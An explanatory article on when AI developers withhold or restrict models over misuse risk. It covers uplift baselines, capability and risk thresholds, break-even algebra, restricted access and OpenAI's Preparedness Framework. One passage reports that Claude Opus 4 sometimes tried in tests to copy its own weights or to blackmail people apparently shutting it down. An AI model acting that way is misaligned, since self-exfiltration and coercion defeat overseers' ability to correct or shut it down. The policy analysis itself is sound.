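# Withholding AI models that might enable harm, and how the risk thresholds are set

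## What does it mean to withhold a model over the risk of enabling harm?

Withholding an AI model means training it but not making it generally available. A company may keep the model to itself permanently, delay its release by some months, or give access only to selected users. Companies often do this because of cost or trade secrecy, but they may also fear that somebody will use the model to cause severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking the computers that run a power grid. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. In April 2026, Anthropic declined to make its Claude Mythos model widely available because, as Mint reported, it was alarmingly good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

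These decisions are hard partly because a dangerous ability is seldom separate from a useful one. Mythos, for example, can also repair the flaws it finds. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives another example in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Skill in biological research speeds up drug discovery but could also lower the barriers to a biological weapon.

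### From internal use to open weights

A language model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run it. Developers can release a model to different degrees. At the most closed level, only the developer's own staff use the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Under restricted access, the developer also lets in outsiders it has vetted. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI gave a model built to find and exploit security flaws to a small group of approved customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Under general release, any customer can use the model on a website or through an API (a connection that lets the customer's software send requests to the model). The developer usually adds safeguards at this step by training the model to refuse certain requests, running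 classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and watching accounts for signs of abuse. With open weights, the developer publishes the file itself.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the same range more finely, into six levels. At the most open level, the developer publishes the training data and code along with the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that people often use "open source" both for that level and for models whose weights anyone can download while other parts stay private.

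As long as the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, it can close an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model altogether, though it cannot take back what a user has already learned. Researchers call this arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes it as access through controlled interfaces, so that the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke permission.

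A developer cannot take back published weights, because copies spread to machines it cannot reach. Solaiman notes that the owners of those machines can more easily disable content filters and other controls. Hardware costs are still a barrier, since ordinary consumer machines are unlikely to run the largest models. Limiting downloads to approved people helps only somewhat, because any of them can pass the weights on. Weights can also leak before a planned release, as Stable Diffusion's did in 2022, twelve days after Stability AI first offered the image generator as a hosted service.

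### Uplift and its baseline

A model enables harm when it raises someone's chance of causing it. For example, a person with basic training in biology who wants to turn a known pathogen into a weapon already has textbooks, published papers and a search engine, but may well get stuck. With the model, they can also have the papers explained and ask why an experiment went wrong. The change in their chance of success is the model's uplift. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that without countermeasures its models would soon be capable of "novice uplift", which Fortune (2025) explained as letting people with limited scientific knowledge create dangerous weapons.

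As a hypothetical example, if one such person in 1,000 succeeded without the model and three in 1,000 succeeded with it, the uplift would be 0.2 percentage points, or a tripling of the success rate. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression than if they had seen only the other.

Both figures depend on what "without the model" covers. Suppose another company's model is already free to download and brings the success rate to 2.5 in 1,000. The new model then adds only 0.05 percentage points to the current rate, though it still adds 0.2 compared with a world without such models. This point of comparison is called the baseline, and companies use different ones. For biology, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021, in a passage quoted by AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The Frontier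 Model Forum found in June 2025 that Anthropic used a fixed baseline of 2023 when it first assessed a model, before counting any safeguards. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared a new model with whatever else was available at the time.

A fixed baseline gives a steady standard, but it can hold back a careful company while less careful ones release similar models, and it doesn't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. A moving baseline avoids both problems but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If ten successive models each raise the novice's chance by 10% relative to the previous model, each increase looks small, but after the tenth the chance is about 2.6 times what it was at the start.

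### Thresholds and residual risk

Companies and governments try to decide in advance at what point a developer must act, and they do this in three main ways.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model gets extra scrutiny. Some experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) liked them because they are easy to measure and outsiders can verify them. Others objected that developers can game them and that they can quickly become ineffective. Participants widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system is too risky, because it is an imperfect proxy for danger.

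A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving a novice real help towards a known biological weapon. A model that reaches the threshold will not necessarily cause harm, but most companies' policies then require the developer to examine it more closely and may require stronger safeguards.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. For example, it could require that a release add no more than a set amount to the yearly chance of an event that kills over 1,000 people. That death toll is one of the criteria for a catastrophic event in the UK's National Risk Register.

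The example of the invented novice also shows how a model's ability differs from its risk. To estimate the risk, the developer also has to estimate how many people would try to cause harm and how much damage a success would do. Suppose 100 people try each year. An uplift of 0.2 percentage points would then mean 0.2 additional successes a year, or one every five years. Safeguards that deny the model's help to nine in ten of those people would reduce this to one every fifty years, without changing the model's underlying ability. The risk that remains is the residual risk.

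Most of the companies' frameworks combine these ideas in what the Frontier Model Forum describes as an "if-then" rule. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to train the model further or release it.

### From GPT-2 to the Seoul commitments

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, no such rule existed. The company had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, could continue a prompt with whole paragraphs of coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts, spam and phishing. These harms are real, but much less severe than the mass casualties that later policies aim to prevent. OpenAI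 published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, its training data and its training code.

It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit who would do so at first and to give the field time for a discussion.

OpenAI then adopted what it called staged release, publishing progressively larger versions of GPT-2 with time to study the effects after each one. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, four outside research groups studied GPT-2, and OpenAI gave its partners what would now be called restricted access to the larger versions, through a secure interface, a non-commercial legal agreement or both. Cornell University asked people to rate the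 credibility of the generated text out of ten. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the next 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism provided a reason against release by showing that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for four different ideologies.

By then others had caught up. A student at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2 and decided against publishing his copy, while a group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that secrecy was no longer workable, since OpenAI had already described and released the smaller model and motivated people could replicate the results. They had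 monitored public forums for misuse and found some talk about spam and phishing but no code. This does not prove that the fear was groundless, because the monitoring covered places where amateurs talk, and the researchers said they could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals. An absence of misuse also would not show whether the delay had prevented any.

OpenAI made an ad hoc decision about GPT-2 after training it. In late 2023, companies began to publish rules in advance. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, the research organisation METR wrote a primer on such policies, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. The Anthropic and OpenAI documents were the first safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

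At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 16 companies. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.

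*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits companies to setting thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". If a model reaches a threshold, they are to develop it further and deploy it only if they assess that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, so the promise covers training as well as release. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether its own safeguards suffice. The thresholds may be based on capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model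 has breached them. The commitments are voluntary, and a company may change its approach if it publicly explains why.

The UK government announced that 27 nations had agreed at the end of the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds of their own. A year later, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that the thresholds in use had still been defined largely by the companies.

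### Misuse and a model's own conduct

Companies held models back in 2026 for two different reasons, and "dangerous" can refer to either. The first is misuse, in which a person intends harm and the model supplies some of the means. Examples are the novice with the pathogen and a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank. The second is the risk that a model will act outside its instructions when no user intends harm. Newman and colleagues recount from Anthropic's own report that Claude Opus 4, which the company released in May 2025, sometimes tried in tests to copy its own weights out of the company's control or to blackmail people who appeared to be shutting it down.

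Withholding a model from the public does more to prevent misuse than to prevent harm from a model that acts on its own initiative. It keeps the model from nearly everyone who would misuse it, apart from thieves and insiders, but the developer's staff may still run it internally with access to real systems. Testers can judge the risk of misuse by comparing what people achieve with and without the model. For autonomous behaviour, the Frontier Model Forum sees no historical precedents or established methods of assessment.

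A single ability can raise both worries. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the model GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A criminal could use that ability against a target, and a model that strayed from its task could use it without anyone directing it. OpenAI therefore treated protection against abuse by users separately from alignment, the work of making a model do what its developers intend.

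## When does a small chance of enabling harm justify withholding?

The Seoul commitments left each company to decide how much risk is too much. A simple rule would be to withhold a model if the chance that its release leads to a catastrophe exceeds a fixed figure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that the main question in choosing this figure is how to weigh possible harms against benefits. They looked at how regulators of aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries had set their limits. Few seemed to have weighed harms against benefits systematically, and most had copied limits from other industries or countries.

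The weighing itself takes a line of algebra. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what the numbers refer to.

### The break-even chance

Let B be the benefit that people lose if the company withholds the model, H the harm that a catastrophe would do, and p the chance that releasing the model causes one. Measure B and H in dollars, and count withholding as zero. Releasing the model brings the benefit B at an expected cost of p times H, so its value is

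B − pH

This is positive when p is smaller than B/H. The break-even chance is therefore

p* = B/H

and the company should withhold the model if the actual chance is higher.

Suppose, using invented figures, that general release would be worth $2 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The break-even chance of catastrophe is then 0.2%. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the break-even chance is 2%. A company that puts the chance at 1% should therefore withhold the model in the first case and release it in the second.

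Economists have used the same condition for AI in general. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) starts with the case where a planner can learn nothing more about a technology. The planner should then adopt it if the benefit exceeds the probability of damage times the size of the damage.

B has to include more than the company's revenue, which Koessler and colleagues point out may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. p has to be the added chance in percentage points rather than a relative increase. In their example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

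A company that considers only its own interests will calculate a different break-even chance. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, describes such a company as maximising its profit minus the share of the harm it would bear itself. Suppose it captures a quarter of the $2 billion benefit and would pay for a twentieth of the $1 trillion harm. Its break-even chance is then $0.5 billion divided by $50 billion, or 1%, five times the figure for society. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, likewise found that firms can adopt a risky technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

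### Restricted access as a third option

Suppose that restricted access keeps 70% of the benefit of general release and only 10% of the risk. Its value is

0.7B − 0.1pH

Restricted access is better than general release when 0.7B − 0.1pH > B − pH, which simplifies to p > B/(3H). It is better than withholding when 0.7B − 0.1pH > 0, or p < 7B/H. With a benefit of $2 billion and a harm of $1 trillion, restricted access is the best choice when the chance of harm is between about 0.07% and 1.4%.

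The table gives the expected value of each option in billions of dollars.

| Chance of catastrophe under general release | General release | Restricted access | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.5 | 1.35 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1% | −8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2% | −18 | −0.6 | 0 |

At 0.2%, a company that thought it could only release or withhold the model would be indifferent between the two, and would overlook a third option worth $1.2 billion.

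This result depends on how well the restriction works. Restricted access is best within some range as long as it keeps a larger share of the benefit than of the risk. If careless vetting or stolen accounts let through half the risk instead of a tenth, the range shrinks to between 0.12% and 0.28%.

Commey uses a decision model to compare a longer list of options: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. The decision model accounts for how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes, how much casual misuse there is, and an extra penalty for open weights because nobody can recall them. Commey ran it on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with few restrictions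 in 6.8%.

These shares are not probabilities, and Commey doesn't present them as such. They change a lot with the range of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with a narrow range and 32.3% with a wide one. The more useful finding is that controlled access was best when casual misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find a substitute.

### What the small chance refers to

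"A small chance of helping someone cause harm" can refer to several different probabilities, which can differ by a factor of 100 or more. It might be the chance that one particular person succeeds in a single attempt that would have failed without the model. It might be the chance that at least one attempt, by anybody, succeeds because of the model. Or it might be the chance that a catastrophe follows. Many successful attempts would not cause a catastrophe, because an attacker can grow a pathogen but fail to spread it, or break into a utility but be removed within the hour.

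Suppose that 1,000 people try to misuse a model and that each has a 1 in 100,000 (0.001%) chance of succeeding because of it. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If one success in ten becomes a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.1%. A company could truthfully describe the risk of this release with any of these three percentages.

Only the last of these belongs in the break-even formula, because H is the cost of a catastrophe. With a break-even chance of 0.2%, a company that mistakenly used the 1% figure would rule out general release, and one that used the 0.001% figure would see no problem. The correct figure, 0.1%, falls in the range where restricted access is best.

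Koessler and colleagues note that the likelihood of an earlier step, such as someone acquiring a biological weapon, is usually easier to estimate than the likelihood of the deaths that might follow. But it is harder to say what likelihood of the earlier step is acceptable.

Forecasters expect AI help in the laboratory to raise the risk of disaster by less than it raises people's skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. Forecasters judged that a fivefold improvement in a future repeat of the trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

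In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, and at 1.5% assuming language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

At $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths would cost $1 trillion, the same as the invented H above. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is six times the break-even chance of 0.2%, but that doesn't show that a company should withhold the next model with those abilities. The experts were estimating the risk in a world where such models exist, which may include several models from several companies. That risk should be compared with a year's gains from all of them, which could be far more than $2 billion.

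### How small chances add up

If each of n independent events has a chance p, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1,000 malicious users each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is just under 1%. If 20 releases each carry an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%.

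Neither calculation is exact if the events are linked. For example, all 1,000 users might need the same material, and none might be able to get it. The chance that at least one succeeds would then be lower than 1%, but several might succeed at once if the material became available. The average number of successes is 0.01 whether or not the events are linked, so the expected harm is also the same if each success does the same damage.

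Twenty releases that each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe together carry an 18% chance, but their benefits also add up. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and each release is worth $2 billion, each release has an expected value of $1 billion after subtracting the expected loss, and all 20 have an expected value of $20 billion. Someone who accepts this reasoning for one release cannot reject it for 20 merely because the total risk is larger.

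Accumulation matters more if society wants to cap the total risk. To keep the combined chance over 20 releases at 1%, each release would have to stay below about 0.05%. Koessler and colleagues say more generally that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios or a shorter period. For example, when American regulators of rocket launches replaced separate limits for three hazards with a combined limit, they set it about three times as high. If a company sets a limit only for each model, its total risk can keep growing as it releases more of them.

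Adding up benefits and harms across releases also fails when a harm would prevent later benefits. A company can't count on the gains from its twentieth release if the third causes a catastrophe that society does not recover from.

### Waiting when a release cannot be undone

The break-even formula treats release as a single decision based on what the company knows today, but the company might learn more by waiting.

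Suppose again that release is worth $2 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The company thinks there is an 85% chance that its model is harmless and a 15% chance that releasing it carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. On average the risk is 0.15%, which is below the break-even chance of 0.2%. Releasing the weights now therefore has an expected value of $0.5 billion.

Suppose also that six months of testing would settle the question, at the cost of a fifth of the benefit. If the model turned out to be harmless, the company would release it and people would gain $1.6 billion. Otherwise the company would withhold it. The expected value of waiting is 85% of $1.6 billion, or $1.36 billion, which is much better than releasing the weights now.

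With a hosted model the company has another possibility. It can release the model now, run the same tests, and withdraw it if the results are bad. If a fifth of the benefit and a fifth of the risk fall in those six months, the expected value is $1.46 billion, slightly better than waiting. The evidence about the model is identical in both cases, and waiting wins only when the company cannot undo the release. (The example assumes that withdrawal removes all later risk, which is too generous, since users keep what they have learned.)

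According to *Metis AI* (2026), Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that when an environmental decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to act differently as new information arrives has a positive "quasi-option value." A calculation that treats the decision as a single choice leaves this value out.

Acemoglu and Lensman applied similar reasoning to AI. In their model, an economy can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing one, sector by sector. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it may be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come. A sector should switch only when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster times the chance of being stuck with the technology times the resulting loss.

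This can justify a slow rollout even for a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about the average outcome. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster-improving technology should generally spread more slowly if its potential damage is large and grows with its abilities. A short delay gives up little compared with the later benefits, while a disaster would be worse.

Their result relies on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate however little they use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only through use. Take two periods of equal weight, a benefit of $2 billion in each, and damage of $1 trillion in each period in which a harmful technology stays in use. If the planner can withdraw the technology after the first period, full adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 0.4%, twice the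 ordinary break-even chance, because the first period shows whether to continue. If the planner can't withdraw it, full adoption is best only below about 0.1%. Just above that, partial adoption is better. (Gans's printed formula for the reversible case has a minus sign where his derivation gives a plus, but this makes almost no difference here.)

Gans mainly considers harms that have precedents, such as misinformation, job losses and threats to cybersecurity. Society can notice some of these harms after they occur and respond to them. His argument for early release is much weaker for engineered pandemics, because the first clear evidence from real use might be the catastrophe itself. The case for testing before release is strong for that kind of harm, even though laboratory tests are imperfect.

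Waiting isn't automatically valuable, however. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about companies deciding when to adopt AI, repeats Adner and Levinthal's caution that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if there is a meaningful decision left to make later. A developer that postpones a release by six months but runs no new tests, builds no better safeguards and would never cancel the release has mostly lost six months of benefits.

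### Expected value and precaution

Some people object to putting such uncertain numbers into a formula and prefer a precautionary principle, which can be weak or strong. Under a weak version, uncertainty about a serious danger is no excuse for failing to take reasonable precautions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 includes a version like this for environmental damage, limited to cost-effective measures. Under a strong version, the developer would have to withhold a model until somebody shows that it is safe, whatever its benefits.

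Weak precaution is largely compatible with expected-value reasoning, which doesn't require certainty either. Suppose a company thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The expected-value calculation should use the average of the three, 0.37%, which is above the break-even chance of 0.2%. Using the middle estimate of 0.1%, which is below break-even, would ignore much of the danger, and no special principle is needed to correct that mistake.

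Many advocates of precaution would go further and add a margin of safety. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend such margins in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* and prefer to err on the side of safety when data are limited. They note that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad plausible range instead of a clear line. Koessler and colleagues think more consequential and irreversible harms should have a larger margin.

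One way to include a margin is to count each dollar of catastrophic harm several times. Counting it five times lowers the break-even chance from 0.2% to 0.04%. *Metis AI* summarizes a similar argument that the philosopher Hans Jonas made in 1979, that people should give disproportionate weight to catastrophic outcomes when the consequences are irreversible.

At a chance of 0.1%, a developer following the stricter rule would reject general release even though its expected value is $1 billion. There are two decent reasons to forgo some of that value. Mistakenly withholding a model is easier to correct than mistakenly releasing its weights. Also, the people who estimate the risk often work for the company that wants to release the model, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a fixed limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. These reasons support some margin but don't establish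 its size, and choosing a margin of five is as much a value judgement as choosing a margin of two.

The strong principle is much harder to defend if "safe" means no risk, since no test can show that the chance of enabling harm is zero. If it means "safe enough", somebody still has to choose a threshold. The principle also applies only to releasing a model, though nobody can show that withholding one is safe either. A withheld model might have helped to stop an epidemic or fix a flaw in hospital software. The strong version's burden of proof remains reasonable. A government or company can require the developer to provide the evidence while still accepting a risk above zero.

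### Would a low threshold forbid all dual-use technology?

Almost any useful technology might help a criminal, and a threshold close enough to zero would have forbidden cars, the internet and chemistry textbooks. Koessler and colleagues discuss a version of this objection in which AI models, like electricity, have so many uses that their developers can neither foresee all the consequences nor take responsibility for them.

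The objection is right about thresholds near zero, but the break-even chance of harm is near zero only when the harm is enormous compared with the benefit. That chance rises with the benefit, and if the benefit exceeds the harm, no probability is high enough to justify withholding. The threshold is therefore higher for a general-purpose technology than for a model whose only real strength is designing toxins.

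Koessler and colleagues also reply that a limit need not cover every consequence. Whoever sets it has to specify which harms count, considering their severity and whether somebody could prevent them later. They think limits on AI developers are especially warranted where a single event could cause large-scale harm and there is no intermediate company to hold accountable. An engineered epidemic fits this description much better than a rise in ordinary fraud.

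The objection does apply to rules that consider only whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to focus mostly on this possibility and less on its likelihood. They warned that the resulting thresholds could be too restrictive, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may improve its defences.

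### Defenders and researchers who go without

Withholding a model also keeps it from people who protect others, such as software maintainers and biologists. Commey argues that this may delay defenders more than attackers, because a state agency or criminal group may steal the weights or find a comparable model elsewhere, while a volunteer who maintains a small software project usually can't.

The break-even formula can count the harm that defenders prevent as a benefit of release. If defenders with access to the model would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, the benefit of release rises from $2 billion to $3 billion and the break-even chance from 0.2% to 0.3%. But how much this changes the result depends on whether defenders can use the model faster than attackers.

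*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies this race for software flaws. In its model, the attacker must either find a flaw, build an exploit and use it, or work backwards from a published patch. The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. The paper sets the length of this last step using industry data in which fixing a flaw takes about 63 days on average.

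In simulations of attackers and defenders using AI models, giving both sides better models did little to help the defender. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the damage hardly changed. When the defender had Mythos and the attacker had only the previous model, the frequency fell to 0.26 and the damage fell by more than a quarter. Giving defenders early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on the pair of models. For Mythos, the best head start was about 168 days.

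The direction of this result is plausible, but the number of days deserves little weight. The researchers had no direct measurements of how well each model performs each step, so they asked five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, to estimate this from benchmark results. They also chose their own figure for the losses from delay. There is some real evidence that early access helps, since Mozilla reportedly used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release of the model.

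In cybersecurity, restricted access is therefore a good reply to the objection only if defenders act quickly. Commey gives a case in which defenders take two years on average to deploy protection and attackers take three months to find a substitute. In that case, a one-year head start has only an 11% chance of working, and extending it indefinitely barely helps. Vetting also tends to miss some defenders. Commey assumes, for illustration, that controlled access gives defenders less than a fifth of the reach they would have with open weights, partly because many independent maintainers know software and local conditions that a selected group does not.

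The reply is less complete for biology. A company can preserve much of the research benefit by giving vetted laboratories access, but a head start is worth less than it is in software. A vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a patch, and it leaves people vulnerable to other pathogens.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

The break-even chance shrinks as the possible harm grows. If a catastrophe would cost $1 quadrillion and releasing the model is worth $2 billion, the break-even chance is 1 in 500,000. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so anyone who can describe a terrible enough outcome can seemingly justify withholding any model.

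The same kind of calculation can also favor releasing the model. Suppose there is a 1 in 400,000 chance that the withheld model would have prevented an equally large catastrophe. That chance is worth $2.5 billion, enough to reverse the decision. When guesses about such small probabilities can decide the answer either way, the calculation is little help in choosing what to do, and it is better to rely on evidence about specific ways the model could cause or prevent harm.

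Ignoring every chance of harm below some minimum would avoid the problem, but a minimum is defensible only if it applies to the total risk across users and releases. Otherwise, a developer could divide a substantial risk among many users or releases until each part fell below the minimum. For example, if each malicious user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, 1,000 such users produce about a 1% chance that at least one succeeds.

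For harms as large as extinction, the answer also depends on values that the dollar figures don't show. Acemoglu and Lensman cite work by Jones on AI that speeds up economic growth but has a small chance of killing everyone. Whether people should use it depends heavily on how averse they are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how much better off more consumption can make them. If there is a limit, even very fast growth may not make up for a small chance of extinction.

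Most arguments about biological misuse do not depend on such extreme numbers. The median expert's estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% a year are uncertain, but they are thousands of times larger than 1 in 500,000, and past epidemics have killed 100,000 people or more. A government can reasonably act on risks of that size without accepting that it must do the same for every imaginable catastrophe.

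## Where do the labs' safety frameworks draw the line?

The companies' safety frameworks contain hardly any numbers for risk, such as a break-even chance. They describe abilities in words instead. Each description has to specify whom the model helps, what that person could then do, how much help counts, and what the help is compared with. Two frameworks that sound alike can still lead to different conclusions about the same model if they differ on one of these points.

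### What OpenAI counts as severe

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, covers only risks of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that shut a port for a week and cost $2 billion would be far below this threshold. OpenAI set the threshold high so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it has other policies for lesser harms.

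The company tracks a type of ability closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** It can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** At least one plausible scenario reaches the scale defined above.
- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using existing tools, for example those of 2021, without frontier AI.
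- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

The three categories that meet the criteria are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The third mostly concerns human control of AI rather than misuse.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the list after deciding that it doesn't fit the criteria, and now handles it through its usage rules and its investigations of influence operations. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list of "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical level. Its reasons were that a bomb-maker would still need fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

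Unlike the first reason, the second concerns only OpenAI's ability to measure the danger, which doesn't change how large the danger is. OpenAI partly addresses this by training its models to refuse high-risk weapons questions anyway and promising to heighten safeguards, in consultation with the US government, if a model could meaningfully help with a nuclear or radiological threat. But the framework doesn't describe any level of nuclear ability at which it forbids a release.

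### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each category of risk it tracks. High covers abilities that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers those that present a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

In biology and chemistry, a model counts as High if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The model's help is compared with what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, which include search engines and published papers but no modern chatbot.

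OpenAI rates a model Critical in biology if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel "Class A" agent, the group in which the US Centers for Disease Control puts anthrax and smallpox. A model is also Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could engineer or synthesise a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI expects that the spread of the first ability could lead to millions of deaths.

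Critical has different criteria from High. It covers help given to experts rather than novices, and new threats rather than known ones, and it drops the 2021 baseline. A specialised tool for designing proteins might therefore reach Critical without first reaching High, because it could help an expert create something new while being useless to a beginner.

The cyber thresholds, by contrast, describe what the model can do without reference to a novice. A model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that would matter in a real operation.

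A model is Critical if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find zero-day flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems and turn them into working exploits. Zero-day flaws are ones the software's maker doesn't know about. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

The levels have different consequences:

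| Level | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| High | Strong security for the model; safeguards against misuse before external deployment | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misconduct before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | The same |

So OpenAI can release a model rated High only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The delay could be short if those safeguards already exist from an earlier release. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during training, even if it never intends to sell the model. When OpenAI published version 2, it had promised to stop at that level but had not yet written the standard it would have to meet to start again.

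The framework also applies when people can use an unchanged model in new ways. OpenAI says that publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) can require a new assessment.

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

In Version 2, OpenAI forecast that it would update the document before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026 it was running out of time to do so. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical cyber threshold, and said the company needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework because models were approaching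 or crossing its thresholds, many of which dated from 2023.

On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the two existing cyber conditions. It also described its safeguards against misuse and against unauthorised action by the model, which had to work during development and before deployment. This could be regarded as the missing Critical standard, although OpenAI set it out in an announcement about one model and concluded there that the model met it. The 2025 text had led readers to expect a general standard first.

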